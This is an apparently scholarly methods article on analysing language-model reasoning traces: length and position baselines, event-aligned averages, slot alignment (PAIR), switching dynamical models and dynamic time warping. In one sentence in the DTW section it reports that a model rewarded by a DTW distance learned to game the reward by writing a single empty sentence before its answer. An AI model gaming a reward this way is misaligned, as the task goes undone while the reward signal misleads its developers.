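A hidden-state measure can have a high AUROC without improving on predictions made from token count alone. When the aim is prediction, the analyst should therefore first test how well length predicts the outcome by itself, and then whether adding the measure improves the prediction. Both tests should use the same traces and the same split between training and test questions.

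The end of the trace is another possible shortcut, because displacement depends on the last hidden state. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read the text of a response. When they removed only the steps that announce the answer, the performance of several detectors changed substantially. The equivalent test for directness is to end the path before the model announces its answer and recalculate it.

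Claims about where something happens in a trace need a baseline that uses only position. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to locate the step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable. They restarted Qwen3 models from various points in incorrect traces and counted how often the continuations reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one after which the success rate stays at or below 10%.

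Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Subhnil and colleagues therefore used as a baseline a simple rule that always predicts the same fraction of the trace. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within two steps of the failing one. For the smaller model, they trained a probe on the hidden states to predict the failing step and tested it on 2,289 traces. It did not beat the rule in any of the ten training runs. For the larger model, the one probe they tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

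The hidden states may still contain some information about the failing step, because averaging five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. Subhnil and colleagues also suspect that their labels are too noisy to reveal a better probe's advantage, since each label is based on 4 to 16 continuations per point. But without the rule as a baseline, a probe that had only learned to point to a late step could have looked successful.

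They applied the same idea to the probe's confidence that the answer would be correct. Confidence was lower at the failing step than elsewhere in the trace. Because it might simply fall with position, they compared the failing step only with steps at a similar relative position. The drop remained in the larger model, but they detected no difference in the smaller one, which had about a tenth as many traces for this comparison.

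A predictor of final correctness also needs a strong baseline. Subhnil and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. They had decided in advance to require an advantage of 0.05 over this classifier, and the probe did not meet that threshold for either model.

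The natural baseline for a method that decides which traces to keep is a fixed limit on length. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi looked for bursts of backtracking, in which the model repeatedly retracts or redoes its work in a short stretch of text. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, they compared a filter based on these bursts with word limits.

| Rule | Accuracy, 2024 and 2025 | Share of traces dropped, 2024 and 2025 |
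|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 73.2%, 64.5% | 0%, 0% |
| At most 10,000 words | 82.9%, 68.0% | 38.6%, 50.0% |
| At most 8,000 words | 71.9%, 54.4% | 49.9%, 61.5% |
| Burst filter | 77.8%, 68.0% | 47.4%, 55.6% |

The limit of 10,000 words does at least as well as the burst filter and drops fewer traces. The filter does much better than the limit of 8,000 words, which drops a share of traces closer to the filter's. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that bursts are most useful when a fixed limit would be too strict.

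The scoring probably exaggerates that advantage. With a limit of 2,000 words, accuracy falls to 10.0% and 6.7%, which are exactly 3 and 2 of the 30 questions in each year. This is probably because accuracy is averaged over questions, and a question with no remaining traces counts as zero. A strict limit would then score badly because it eliminates whole questions, even if the traces it keeps are usually right.

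A second version of the filter runs at 2,000 words and uses only the text so far. Its accuracy for the two years is 73.5% and 64.5%, far above that of the fixed limit at 2,000 words. But the fixed limit keeps only traces that have already finished, while the filter lets the traces it keeps continue until they finish. The filter drops 21.7% and 27.0% of traces, and compared with keeping every trace, it improves accuracy by 0.3 points in one year and not at all in the other.

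### A random-walk comparison

An analyst can also compare each path with random paths built from its own steps. *Directional Locomotion of C. elegans in the Absence of External Stimuli* uses this method on worm tracks. For each recorded track, the researchers generated 100,000 synthetic tracks with the same number of steps, drawing step sizes and turning angles at random from the original. They then calculated how often a synthetic track ended at least as far from its start as the real one did. If this happened rarely, the worm's movement was more directed than its individual steps and turns would explain.

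For hidden states, shuffling the order of the steps would not work. Displacement is the sum of the steps, and the sum is the same in any order. A simple alternative is to reverse the direction of each step at random. This leaves the path length unchanged, and the typical displacement becomes the square root of the sum of the squared step lengths. Dividing the real displacement by it gives

$$R = \frac{\lVert h_N - h_0 \rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert^2}}.$$

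For a random walk, $R$ is about 1 at every length, even when the steps differ in size, so $R$ corrects for length without fitting a curve. But if the states scatter around a fixed point, $R$ falls as $N^{-1/2}$, and if they drift steadily, it rises with length. A value far from 1 is evidence that the path isn't a simple random walk, but comparing $R$ between correct and incorrect traces still requires traces of similar length.

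## Aligning by steps, events and inferred states

Reducing each trace to a single number discards timing, and matching traces by token count or fraction of trace length can pair moments when the model is doing different kinds of work. An analyst interested in a particular event, such as the first time the model states an answer, can instead align traces by measuring position relative to that event.

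### Setting an event to zero

Statisticians call such an event a landmark. The analyst finds the token $b_i$ where it occurs in trace $i$, counts every other token from there, and averages the scores at each distance $\tau$:

$$\bar a(\tau) = \frac{1}{n(\tau)} \sum_{i} s_i(b_i + \tau),$$

where the sum covers only the $n(\tau)$ traces that have a token at that distance. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) uses this formula for models that predict how objects move, with zero at the moment when two objects touch or one becomes hidden.

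Alignment solves the earlier problem of jumps averaging into a ramp. If every trace jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at a different point, shifting each trace to put its jump at position zero makes the average a single step from 0.2 to 0.8.

But $n(\tau)$ now falls in both directions. Suppose half the traces are easy, with a constant score of 0.2 and a first answer at token 300, and half are hard, with a constant score of 0.6 and a first answer at token 1,500. More than 300 tokens before the answer, only the hard traces have any tokens, so the average is 0.6. Closer to the answer, both groups contribute and the average is 0.4. The plot therefore drops suddenly 300 tokens before the answer, although no trace's score changed. The simplest way to avoid this is to plot only the distances that every trace covers.

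### Start, end or first answer

Neuroscientists routinely align the same recordings in two ways. In an EEG experiment, electrodes on the scalp record brain activity while a person responds to pictures or sounds by pressing a button. A stimulus-locked average sets time zero when the picture or sound begins, and a response-locked average sets it at the button press. *Electroencephalographic Brain Dynamics Following Manually Responded Visual Targets* plots both side by side for 15 people, who typically responded after about 350 milliseconds. In *Odd-even oddball task*, one wave looks smeared in the stimulus-locked plot but clusters tightly around the response in the response-locked plot.

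Both studies also show single trials as a heatmap, with one row per trial, sorted by reaction time. The equivalent for reasoning has one row per trace, sorted by the position of the first answer. A change tied to the start of the trace forms a vertical band, while a change tied to the answer follows the slanting line formed by the answer positions. The heatmap is a good first check because it doesn't average across traces.

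Aligning recordings to one event can make the effect of another look like a gradual build-up. Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, recorded EEG while people chose between pairs of consumer goods. Many researchers had interpreted activity that ramps up before a response as the brain accumulating evidence for a choice. Frömer and colleagues found that a reaction to seeing the options could produce the same ramp when they aligned the recordings to the response. When they reanalyzed four earlier studies, modeling activity tied to the options and activity tied to the response together, the signs of accumulation in the response-aligned activity disappeared.

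The same thing can happen with traces. Suppose every trace scores 0.2 for its first 200 tokens and 0.5 afterward, and the first answers are spread evenly between tokens 200 and 1,000. Nothing happens to the score at the answer, but the aligned average climbs toward it:

| Tokens before the first answer | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

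For example, half of the traces that reach back 600 tokens before the answer are still in their first 200 tokens at that point. A reader would probably conclude that confidence builds for hundreds of tokens before the model answers.

The remedy is to estimate both curves in one regression,

$$s_i(t) = f(t) + g(t - b_i) + \text{noise},$$

where $f$ depends on the distance from the start and $g$ on the distance from the answer. In the example, $f$ has a step at token 200 and $g$ is flat. The regression works only if the position of the answer varies between traces. If each trace also has its own baseline, the regression can't separate a steady rise since the start from a steady rise toward the answer, because within one trace the two clocks differ by a constant. For traces that end naturally, a third curve can count back from the end.

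"The answer" also needs a definition. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) look for answer proposals, which are sentences that contain an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. They exclude hedged guesses such as "maybe the answer is X". They studied three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average.

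The first and last proposals are different landmarks. A proposal in the middle of a trace was immediately followed by a word like "wait" or "but" at least half the time, compared with about 2% of the time or less for the last proposal. An average aligned to the first proposal would mostly show the start of checking, while one aligned to the last would show the model finishing.

Using every proposal as a zero point would let traces with three or more distinct answers dominate the result, because they contained 17 to 27 proposals on average. Averaging within each trace first avoids this.

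### Missing, misplaced and circular landmarks

Aligning traces to an event excludes those without it, and the excluded traces are rarely a random sample. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. It counts an attempt as backtracking if the model holds one leading answer for at least three steps, then holds a different one for at least three steps and finishes with that second answer. In the study, 32% of attempts met this definition, and they were 34% more accurate than the rest. Aligning to backtracking would therefore exclude about two-thirds of the attempts and bias the sample toward the more accurate ones.

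A length cap can exclude ordinary traces that have not yet stated an answer. Cheng and colleagues kept only traces in which the model reached a final answer within 32,768 tokens. An analyst should report what share of the traces in each group contains the landmark. Traces without it can still serve as a comparison if the analyst gives each one a substitute zero point, drawn from the landmark's positions in traces of similar length.

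Errors in detecting events blur the average. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* describes this problem in EEG. Volunteers told to be accurate had a larger average peak after mistakes than volunteers told to be fast. The individual peaks could still have been the same size if their timing varied more under speed instructions, because averaging peaks that occur at different times produces a lower, wider peak.

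If every trace has a 20-token burst of height 1 at the landmark, the average across traces peaks at 0.5 when the detected positions are spread evenly over 40 tokens, and at 0.2 when they are spread over 100. A detector that is less precise on incorrect traces would therefore make their bursts look weaker. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to find proposals, and 89% of those it marked agreed with human labels. If a detector misses the first proposal in a trace, the trace is aligned to the second instead.

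The most serious risk is circularity, in which the analyst chooses the landmark using the same signal that the plot displays. For example, if an analyst generates random walks of 100 standard normal steps and aligns each walk at its largest upward step, the average jumps by about 2.5 at the landmark and drifts slightly downward on both sides. This looks like a sudden transition, even though the walks are only noise.

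*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines double dipping as using the same data to select a feature and then to test it. Looking at a plot before choosing what to test has the same effect. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an EEG study that chose its time windows after inspecting the difference between conditions, and notes that this inflates false positives unless the analyst corrects for it. The landmark should therefore come from another source, such as the text, or from a separate half of the questions.

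Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use a landmark that carries this risk. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence in that answer. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence after which confidence rises most, so confidence aligned to this boundary must jump at position zero.

Scalena and colleagues have better evidence than the jump itself, because the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b. The ratio would be only about 1.2 in the random walks above, so selecting the largest rise alone is unlikely to explain the result. However, they also dropped traces in which the model was already correct without reasoning, or in which confidence in the right answer rose by less than 0.5 overall, so the remaining traces all contain a large rise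 somewhere.

The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in a Gemma model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. At the 30% mark of a rescaled plot, Gemma would typically be past its boundary while gpt-oss-20b would still be short of it. Locating the boundary requires forcing the model to answer after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to find it from activations. On the benchmark used for training, the probes picked the exact sentence in 27% of traces for gpt-oss-20b, 15% for Gemma and 4% for Qwen3-14B. Aligning traces to the probes' predictions would therefore blur the average considerably.

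### Numbered steps

Some models number their steps, which gives each trace several landmarks in the text. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) told three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. They recorded the hidden state at the token just before each marker and just before the final answer.

For each step number, Sun and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish that step's states from those of all other steps. Accuracy was above 0.99 for Step 1 at every layer, and reached that level by layer 2 for Step 2. For Step 5, it began between 0.58 and 0.77, depending on the model, and passed 0.90 only after layer 6. They conclude that the model keeps track of its progress through the solution.

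The Step 1 result probably has a simpler explanation. The token before "Step 1:" is normally the last token of the prompt, and the prompt ends the same way for every question. The Step 5 figure also needs a baseline. The instruction-tuned model's solutions had a median of four steps and a mean of 4.5, so at most about one step state in nine came from Step 5. On an unbalanced test set, a classifier that always predicted "not Step 5" would be about 89% accurate.

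Responses without numbered steps provide more persuasive evidence. When Sun and colleagues removed the formatting instructions, the instruction-tuned model still wrote "Step X:" in 64.5% of its responses to GSM8K. The others used paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block. The original probes still identified a segment's position in these other formats, with accuracies above 0.84 at the best layer.

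Even so, a step number doesn't mark the same amount of progress in every solution. Responses averaged 4.6 segments when the model wrote "Step X:" and 7.6 when it used separate lines. The median number of steps was four for the instruction-tuned model and six for the base model, so Step 4 often ends one solution but falls in the middle of another.

Sun and colleagues deal with this by counting early steps from the start and late steps from the end. The table shows how far the final-layer state moved between landmarks in the instruction-tuned model on GSM8K.

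| Transition | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The two groups move almost the same distance early on and diverge late. A classifier using late features predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer, compared with about 0.63 for early features. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65. When Sun and colleagues balanced the two groups by length, the late features still reached 0.85, so length doesn't explain the result.

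Question difficulty might explain the differences between correct and incorrect traces. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each question had only one trace, and every comparison of correct with incorrect traces also compared different questions. The classifier also depended heavily on the format, and its AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.87 to 0.60 without the prompt's instruction to number the steps.

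### Slots instead of step numbers

He and colleagues address both problems with PAIR, short for Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning. They sort the steps of each trace into a fixed number of slots and compare correct with incorrect traces only within the same question and slot.

If a trace has $L$ steps and there are $K$ slots, step $j$ goes into slot

$$b_j = 1 + \text{round}\!\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{\max(L-1,\,1)}\right).$$

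The number of slots, $K$, is the most common number of steps in the training traces. With $K = 5$, the steps of a three-step trace go into slots 1, 3 and 5, leaving slots 2 and 4 empty. The steps of an eight-step trace go into slots 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

These slots still rescale each trace linearly, but by steps instead of tokens. Suppose a short solution has three steps (setup, calculation and answer), and a long one has the same three followed by five checks. The calculation is in slot 3 of the short trace but slot 2 of the long one, whose slot 3 contains only checking. Counting steps removes the effect of sentence length but makes the result depend on the rules for detecting steps. He et al. treat words such as "next" and "then" as step markers unless the response already has numbered steps. Adding numbers to a response can therefore change which slot a sentence belongs to.

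Within each slot, PAIR takes a state $h^+$ from a correct trace and a state $h^-$ from an incorrect trace on the same question. It then trains a linear score $s$ so that

$$P(h^+ \text{ is the correct one}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(h^+) - s(h^-))}}$$

is as high as possible. Anything that the question adds equally to both states cancels in the subtraction, so the score can't succeed by recognizing easy questions.

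The motivation is the drop in AUROC described earlier, which He and colleagues found when they evaluated ordinary probes within questions. Those probes read the state only 15% of the way through each trace, so later states may be more informative. In a related test on GSM8K, they made two models answer from early parts of their traces, 128 times each. The answers were almost never right, although a probe could already predict whether the full trace would succeed. At that point the probe was probably detecting how hard the question was.

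PAIR predicts correctness within questions much better than probes trained in the usual way. The table shows the within-question AUROC, averaged over four models and three benchmarks.

| Method | State it uses | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute step | Third step | One trace per question | 0.57 |
| Normalized step | Step nearest 80% of the way through | One trace per question | 0.64 |
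| Pre-answer | Four tokens before the answer | One trace per question | 0.72 |
| PAIR | Final slot | Correct–incorrect pairs within questions | 0.80 |

PAIR differs from the normalized-step method in both its training data and the position of the state, so its advantage may not come from alignment alone. The pre-answer method helps separate the two effects. It uses the same training data as the normalized-step method but a later state, and gains 0.08 over it. PAIR's final slot is close to the pre-answer position, since it contains the last step before the conclusion, and PAIR gains another 0.08. Roughly half of PAIR's advantage over the normalized-step method therefore seems to come from using a later state, and half from training on pairs within questions.

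The slots may contribute very little to this result. The formula puts the last step in the last slot for any $K$, so the final-slot score is essentially aligned to the end of the trace. The gain of 0.07 from the third step to the 80% step is the closest test of relative position, but the 80% step is also generally later in the trace than the third step.

He and colleagues also measured how well states cluster by position, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), and found 0.36 for absolute steps and 0.53 for slots. But they grouped absolute steps across different questions and slots within single questions, so this comparison also changed two things at once. A clean test would train with and without slots on both within-question pairs and single traces, using the middle of the trace as well as its end.

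### Inferring states instead of choosing landmarks

A switching dynamical model needs no landmark and no common clock. It assumes that the trace is always in one of $K$ hidden states, each with its own rule for how the activations change, and it estimates the states and rules from the data. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, use it to compare reasoning models with the base models they came from. They take the activation at the end of each sentence and compress it to a short vector $z_t$. The model is then

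$$P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i) = T_{ij}, \qquad z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}.$$

The states are inferred modes such as "calculating" or "checking", although the method labels them only by number. The analyst can compare how much time traces spend in each state and how often they switch between states.

There is reasonable evidence that switching models capture real structure in reasoning traces. In Carson and Reisizadeh's earlier work, a model with four states explained about 68% of the variance in the next sentence's activations, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each trace, the switching model predicted worse than a single rule. They also had a language model label each sentence by its role. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, a single state contained 78% of the sentences that managed uncertainty and 68% of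 those that checked earlier work.

Their main comparison uses persistence, the share of sentences after which the state stays the same, and the effective number of states. The effective number is $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the time spent in each state. It is 2 for two states used equally and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. A third measure, transition structure, is the average distance between the estimated transition probabilities and completely even switching. Harrasse and colleagues emphasize this measure because it is higher for the reasoning model in all four pairs.

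But if no switch to a different state has a probability above $1/K$, this distance equals persistence minus $1/K$. The last column shows this difference, calculated using the effective number of states. Each cell lists the base model's value first and the reasoning model's second.

| Model pair | Effective states | Persistence | Transition structure | Persistence minus 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
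| Llama 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

The last two columns agree to within 0.02 everywhere. The most consistent finding therefore provides almost no information beyond the other two measures, and little about which states follow which.

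Both measures can depend on trace length. Suppose a trace has 5 sentences of setup, 10 of calculation and 5 of checking. It switches state twice in 19 transitions, so its persistence is 0.89. If the checking grows to 45 sentences, persistence rises to 0.97 and the share of time spent checking rises from 25% to 75%, although the trace passes through the same three states in the same order.

Harrasse and colleagues choose the number of states using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), so the number can grow with trace length. BIC accepts an extra state if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds a penalty, which is the number of new parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. Suppose an extra state needs 100 parameters and raises the log-likelihood by 0.01 per sentence. With 10,000 sentences, twice the gain is 200 and the penalty is 921, so BIC rejects the state. With 100,000 sentences,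 twice the gain is 2,000 and the penalty is 1,151, so BIC accepts it.

Harrasse and colleagues ran several useful controls, but none for length. In one control, they fixed the number of states at five and used only GSM8K problems that both models solved. The average unbroken run in a single state was 2.9 sentences in the 14-billion-parameter base model and 8.7 in the reasoning model. Differences in accuracy or the number of states therefore can't explain the longer runs, but differences in trace length still could, since a trace of six sentences can't contain a run of eight.

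Persistence also depends on the chosen number of states, $K$. Harrasse and colleagues prove that if $K$ is too large, the model can split one real state into copies with identical rules. The fit does not change, but switches between the copies count as changes of state. If a state has a 90% chance of continuing and the trace moves at random between two copies of it, each copy has only a 45% chance of continuing.

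A safer way to compare correct and incorrect traces from one model is to fit a single switching model to both groups, so that state 3 means the same thing in each. The analyst can then calculate the transitions for each trace and compare traces of similar length on the same question. Adding "ended" as a state includes stopping in the model, so a group that finishes sooner has a higher probability of moving to that state.

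## Time warping and curve registration

Time warping compares activation curves directly and estimates how to stretch or compress each one so that similar parts line up. It does not require an event that an analyst can find in the text, as landmark alignment does, or a set of states with fixed rules, as a switching model does. The relative-position axis that Furuya and Tanimura used is the simplest version, because it stretches every part of a trace equally. More flexible methods can stretch the setup and compress the checking, but they can also align noise, which makes traces look more similar than they are.

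### Dynamic time warping

Engineers developed dynamic time warping (DTW) to recognize spoken words, because people say the same word at different speeds. *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition* (Sakoe and Chiba, 1978) describes the method and the limits it needs on warping.

Take two score curves, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b_1, \dots, b_m$, and build a table whose cell $(i, j)$ contains the cost of pairing token $i$ with token $j$, for example $C_{i,j} = |a_i - b_j|$. A path from the first cell, $(1,1)$, to the last, $(n,m)$, pairs up all the tokens. Each step moves forward by one token in one trace or in both, so the path never goes back in time and never skips a token. The DTW distance is the lowest total cost of any such path. To find it, the analyst fills in a second table cell by cell:

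$$D_{i,j} = \min(D_{i-1,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i,j-1}) + C_{i,j}.$$

Suppose the curves are $a = (0,0,1,0)$ and $b = (0,1,0,0)$. Compared point by point, they are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The accumulated costs are:

| | $b_1 = 0$ | $b_2 = 1$ | $b_3 = 0$ | $b_4 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_3 = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $a_4 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

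The last cell is 0, so the curves are identical after warping. The best path pairs $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, the two peaks with each other, and $a_4$ with $b_3$ and $b_4$. The curves differed only in that one peaked a token later, and DTW removed that difference. If correct traces peaked at token 400 and incorrect ones at token 4,000, unrestricted DTW could remove that difference too.

Sakoe and Chiba limit the warping with a band, which allows only pairs with $|i - j| \le r$, and a slope constraint, which requires at least $n'$ diagonal steps after every $m'$ steps along one axis. They measure the slope constraint's strength by $P = n'/m'$. At $P = 1$, neither recording can run more than about twice as fast as the other. In tests with ten speakers saying Japanese digits, $P = 1$ did at least as well as any looser setting. They warn that too much flexibility makes different words harder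 to tell apart.

Both limits are hard to apply to reasoning traces. If one trace has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000, the band needs an $r$ of at least 3,000 to reach the last cell, which lets each token in the short trace match any of at least 3,000 tokens in the long one. At $P = 1$, no path between these traces is allowed. A common solution is to center the band on the straight line between the first and last cells, which means starting from uniform stretching. *DWA-KD* (2026), which uses DTW to train a small language model to imitate a larger one, blends that line with a center estimated from attention between the two models' tokens.

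The total DTW distance also grows with length. If every pair of tokens differs by 0.1, a path of 1,000 pairs has a total of 100 and a path of 4,000 has a total of 400. Sakoe and Chiba therefore count each diagonal step twice and divide the total by the combined length, $n + m$. *MOSS-ChatV* (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning that was close, under DTW, to an annotated example. This distance also grew with length, and the model learned to minimize it by writing a single empty sentence before its answer.

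### Uses on language models, and a test with noise

A few studies apply DTW to language models, though seldom to compare groups of traces. In the closest study, *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), tiny random changes were made to the embedded prompt of a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, to measure how far apart the resulting hidden-state trajectories moved. Typically both runs produced the same tokens for a while, then separated abruptly once one token differed. DTW was one of several distances used, and it was calculated inside a window that advances at the same rate along both trajectories, so it can correct only small differences in timing. If one run used an extra 500 tokens to restate the question, a short window would still compare different stages of the reasoning.

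*DRIFTLENS* (2026) applies DTW to text. It uses a language model to label each reasoning step, then compares the sequence of labels with the sequence for the same model's reasoning on the same question without added memory. It divides the total mismatch by the length of the longer sequence, giving a score from 0 to 1. But DTW can match one label to many copies of itself without penalty, so the distance between "setup, calculation, check" and "setup, calculation, check, check, check" is 0. In the experiment described earlier, when the irrelevant Shakespeare passage shortened reasoning, most of the lost text came after the first candidate answer. A score like this could miss much of that change. *DRIFTLENS* also reports a second score that includes how often each label occurs, which would detect the change.

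The choice of layer and distance measure affects which tokens DTW pairs. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) aligns speech with text inside a model that accepts both, and repeats the alignment at four layers, with two distance measures, and with and without a band. The same check is sensible for reasoning traces.

One check on dynamic time warping (DTW) is to run it on noise. If a score is 0 or 1 at random at every token, two independent traces of 100 tokens will disagree at about 50 positions. The best warping path between them typically leaves only 3 or 4 mismatches, because DTW can stretch each run of equal values to match a run in the other trace. Mismatches remain mainly when one trace has more runs than the other. A low DTW distance is therefore weak evidence that two traces share any structure, unless it is well below the distance between traces with the same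 noise and no shared structure.

### Open ends, averages and soft-DTW

Standard DTW pairs the first token of one trace with the first token of the other, and the last token with the last. Rabiner, Rosenberg and Levinson (1978), in *Considerations in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Discrete Word Recognition*, objected that speech recordings often don't satisfy this requirement. Open-ended DTW no longer requires the last tokens to be paired. If $a$ was cut off at the token cap and $b$ is complete, the path must use all of $a$ but may stop anywhere in $b$, so the distance is the smallest value of $D_{n,j}$ over all $j$.

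A path that stops early adds up distances over fewer pairs, which would favor short matches. One remedy is to count each token of the capped trace exactly once, as in Sakoe and Chiba's asymmetric version of DTW. Even then, a trace whose score is flat near the cap fits equally well along any flat part of the complete trace, so the stopping point may mean very little.

Averaging under DTW is harder than measuring a distance. *Nonsmooth Analysis and Subgradient Methods* (2017) defines the mean of $N$ series as any series $x$ that minimizes

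$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{dtw}^2(x, x^{(k)}),$$

and notes that nobody knows an efficient algorithm guaranteed to find the minimum. The usual approximation is barycenter averaging, which Petitjean and colleagues introduced in *A global averaging method for dynamic time warping, with applications to clustering* (2011). It starts with a trial average, aligns every series to it, replaces each point with the mean of all the values matched to that point, and repeats.

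In the four-token example, the ordinary average is $(0, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which has a lower, wider peak than either series. Barycenter averaging keeps the full height, but it returns $(0,0,1,0)$ if it starts from $a$ and $(0,1,0,0)$ if it starts from $b$. Both results have $F = 0$, so both are correct means. The position of the peak depends only on the starting point, so such an average doesn't reliably show when an event occurs.

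Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replaced the minimum in the recursion with a smooth version,

$$\text{softmin}_\gamma(x, y, z) = -\gamma \log\left(e^{-x/\gamma} + e^{-y/\gamma} + e^{-z/\gamma}\right),$$

which takes all alignments into account instead of only the cheapest. The result changes smoothly with the data, so standard optimization methods can use it, and Cuturi and Blondel report much better averages than barycenter averaging gives.

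Soft-DTW isn't a true distance. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) shows that it can be negative and that, with squared differences as the cost, the series closest to a given one is never that series itself. For two identical flat series, every alignment costs 0, so soft-DTW equals minus $\gamma$ times the logarithm of the number of alignments. With $\gamma = 1$, this is $-1.1$ when each series has two tokens and $-4.1$ when each has four. Longer traces have more alignments, which lowers the value, so length affects the comparison again. The paper's correction subtracts half of each series' soft-DTW value with itself, which makes the result 0 for identical series.

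### Warping functions, amplitude and phase

DTW pairs individual tokens and can make a curve stop and start abruptly. For smooth curves, statisticians usually estimate a warping function instead. If $y_i(t)$ is the observed curve, the aligned one is

$$x_i(t) = y_i(h_i(t)),$$

where $h_i$ always increases. Differences that remain between the aligned curves are amplitude variation, and differences between the functions $h_i$ are phase variation. Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, illustrate the need for this with chemical spectra of 40 wines. The wines have similar peaks, but acidity shifts them sideways. In the ordinary average, the peaks are lower and wider than in almost every wine, and they have a step on one side that appears in none of them.

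Whether a difference counts as amplitude or phase can depend on the analyst. Marron and colleagues give the example of parallel straight lines. Suppose the scores of two traces both rise by 0.1 per thousand tokens, but one trace's score is always 0.1 higher. That trace could have a higher baseline or be 1,000 tokens ahead, and we can't tell which from the curves alone. Independent evidence, such as the position of the first answer in the text, might distinguish the two.

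Estimating $h$ by minimizing the squared difference between each warped curve and a template can go wrong, because a flexible warp can reduce the difference without improving the alignment. Marron and colleagues compared a bell-shaped curve with a taller copy of itself. The peaks were already aligned, so no warping was needed. Least squares still reduced the squared error from 0.500 to 0.024 by squeezing the unmatched part of the curve into a thin spike, a distortion called pinching.

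With least squares, the result also depends on which trace serves as the template. Suppose one trace peaks at 2 and the other at 1. If the taller trace is warped to match the shorter one, the warp can compress the part above 1 into so short an interval that the error almost vanishes and the two look nearly identical. If the shorter trace is warped instead, no warp can raise its peak, so the two can still look clearly different.

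### The square-root velocity transform

Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric*, avoid pinching by comparing a transform of each curve's slope:

$$q(t) = \frac{f'(t)}{\sqrt{|f'(t)|}}.$$

This is the square root of the size of the slope, with the slope's sign. Warping $f$ by $h$ changes $q(t)$ to $q(h(t))\sqrt{h'(t)}$. Rushing through part of a curve makes it steeper but also narrower, and with this transform the two effects cancel exactly:

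$$\int q(h(t))^2\, h'(t)\, dt = \int q(s)^2\, ds = \int |f'(s)|\, ds.$$

The last integral is the total amount by which the curve rises and falls, which warping doesn't change. It is 2 for a single peak of height 1 and 4 for the same peak at height 2. The two transforms therefore have lengths $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, so they are at least $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$ apart under any warp. They are exactly that far apart with no warp, so warping can't improve the fit.

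Distances measured this way are the same whichever curve the analyst warps. To build a template, Srivastava and colleagues start from one of the curves, align all the others to it, average the transforms and repeat. They then adjust the template so that the average warp leaves time unchanged. In a simulation with 21 two-peaked curves that differed only in height, the method correctly estimated almost no warping.

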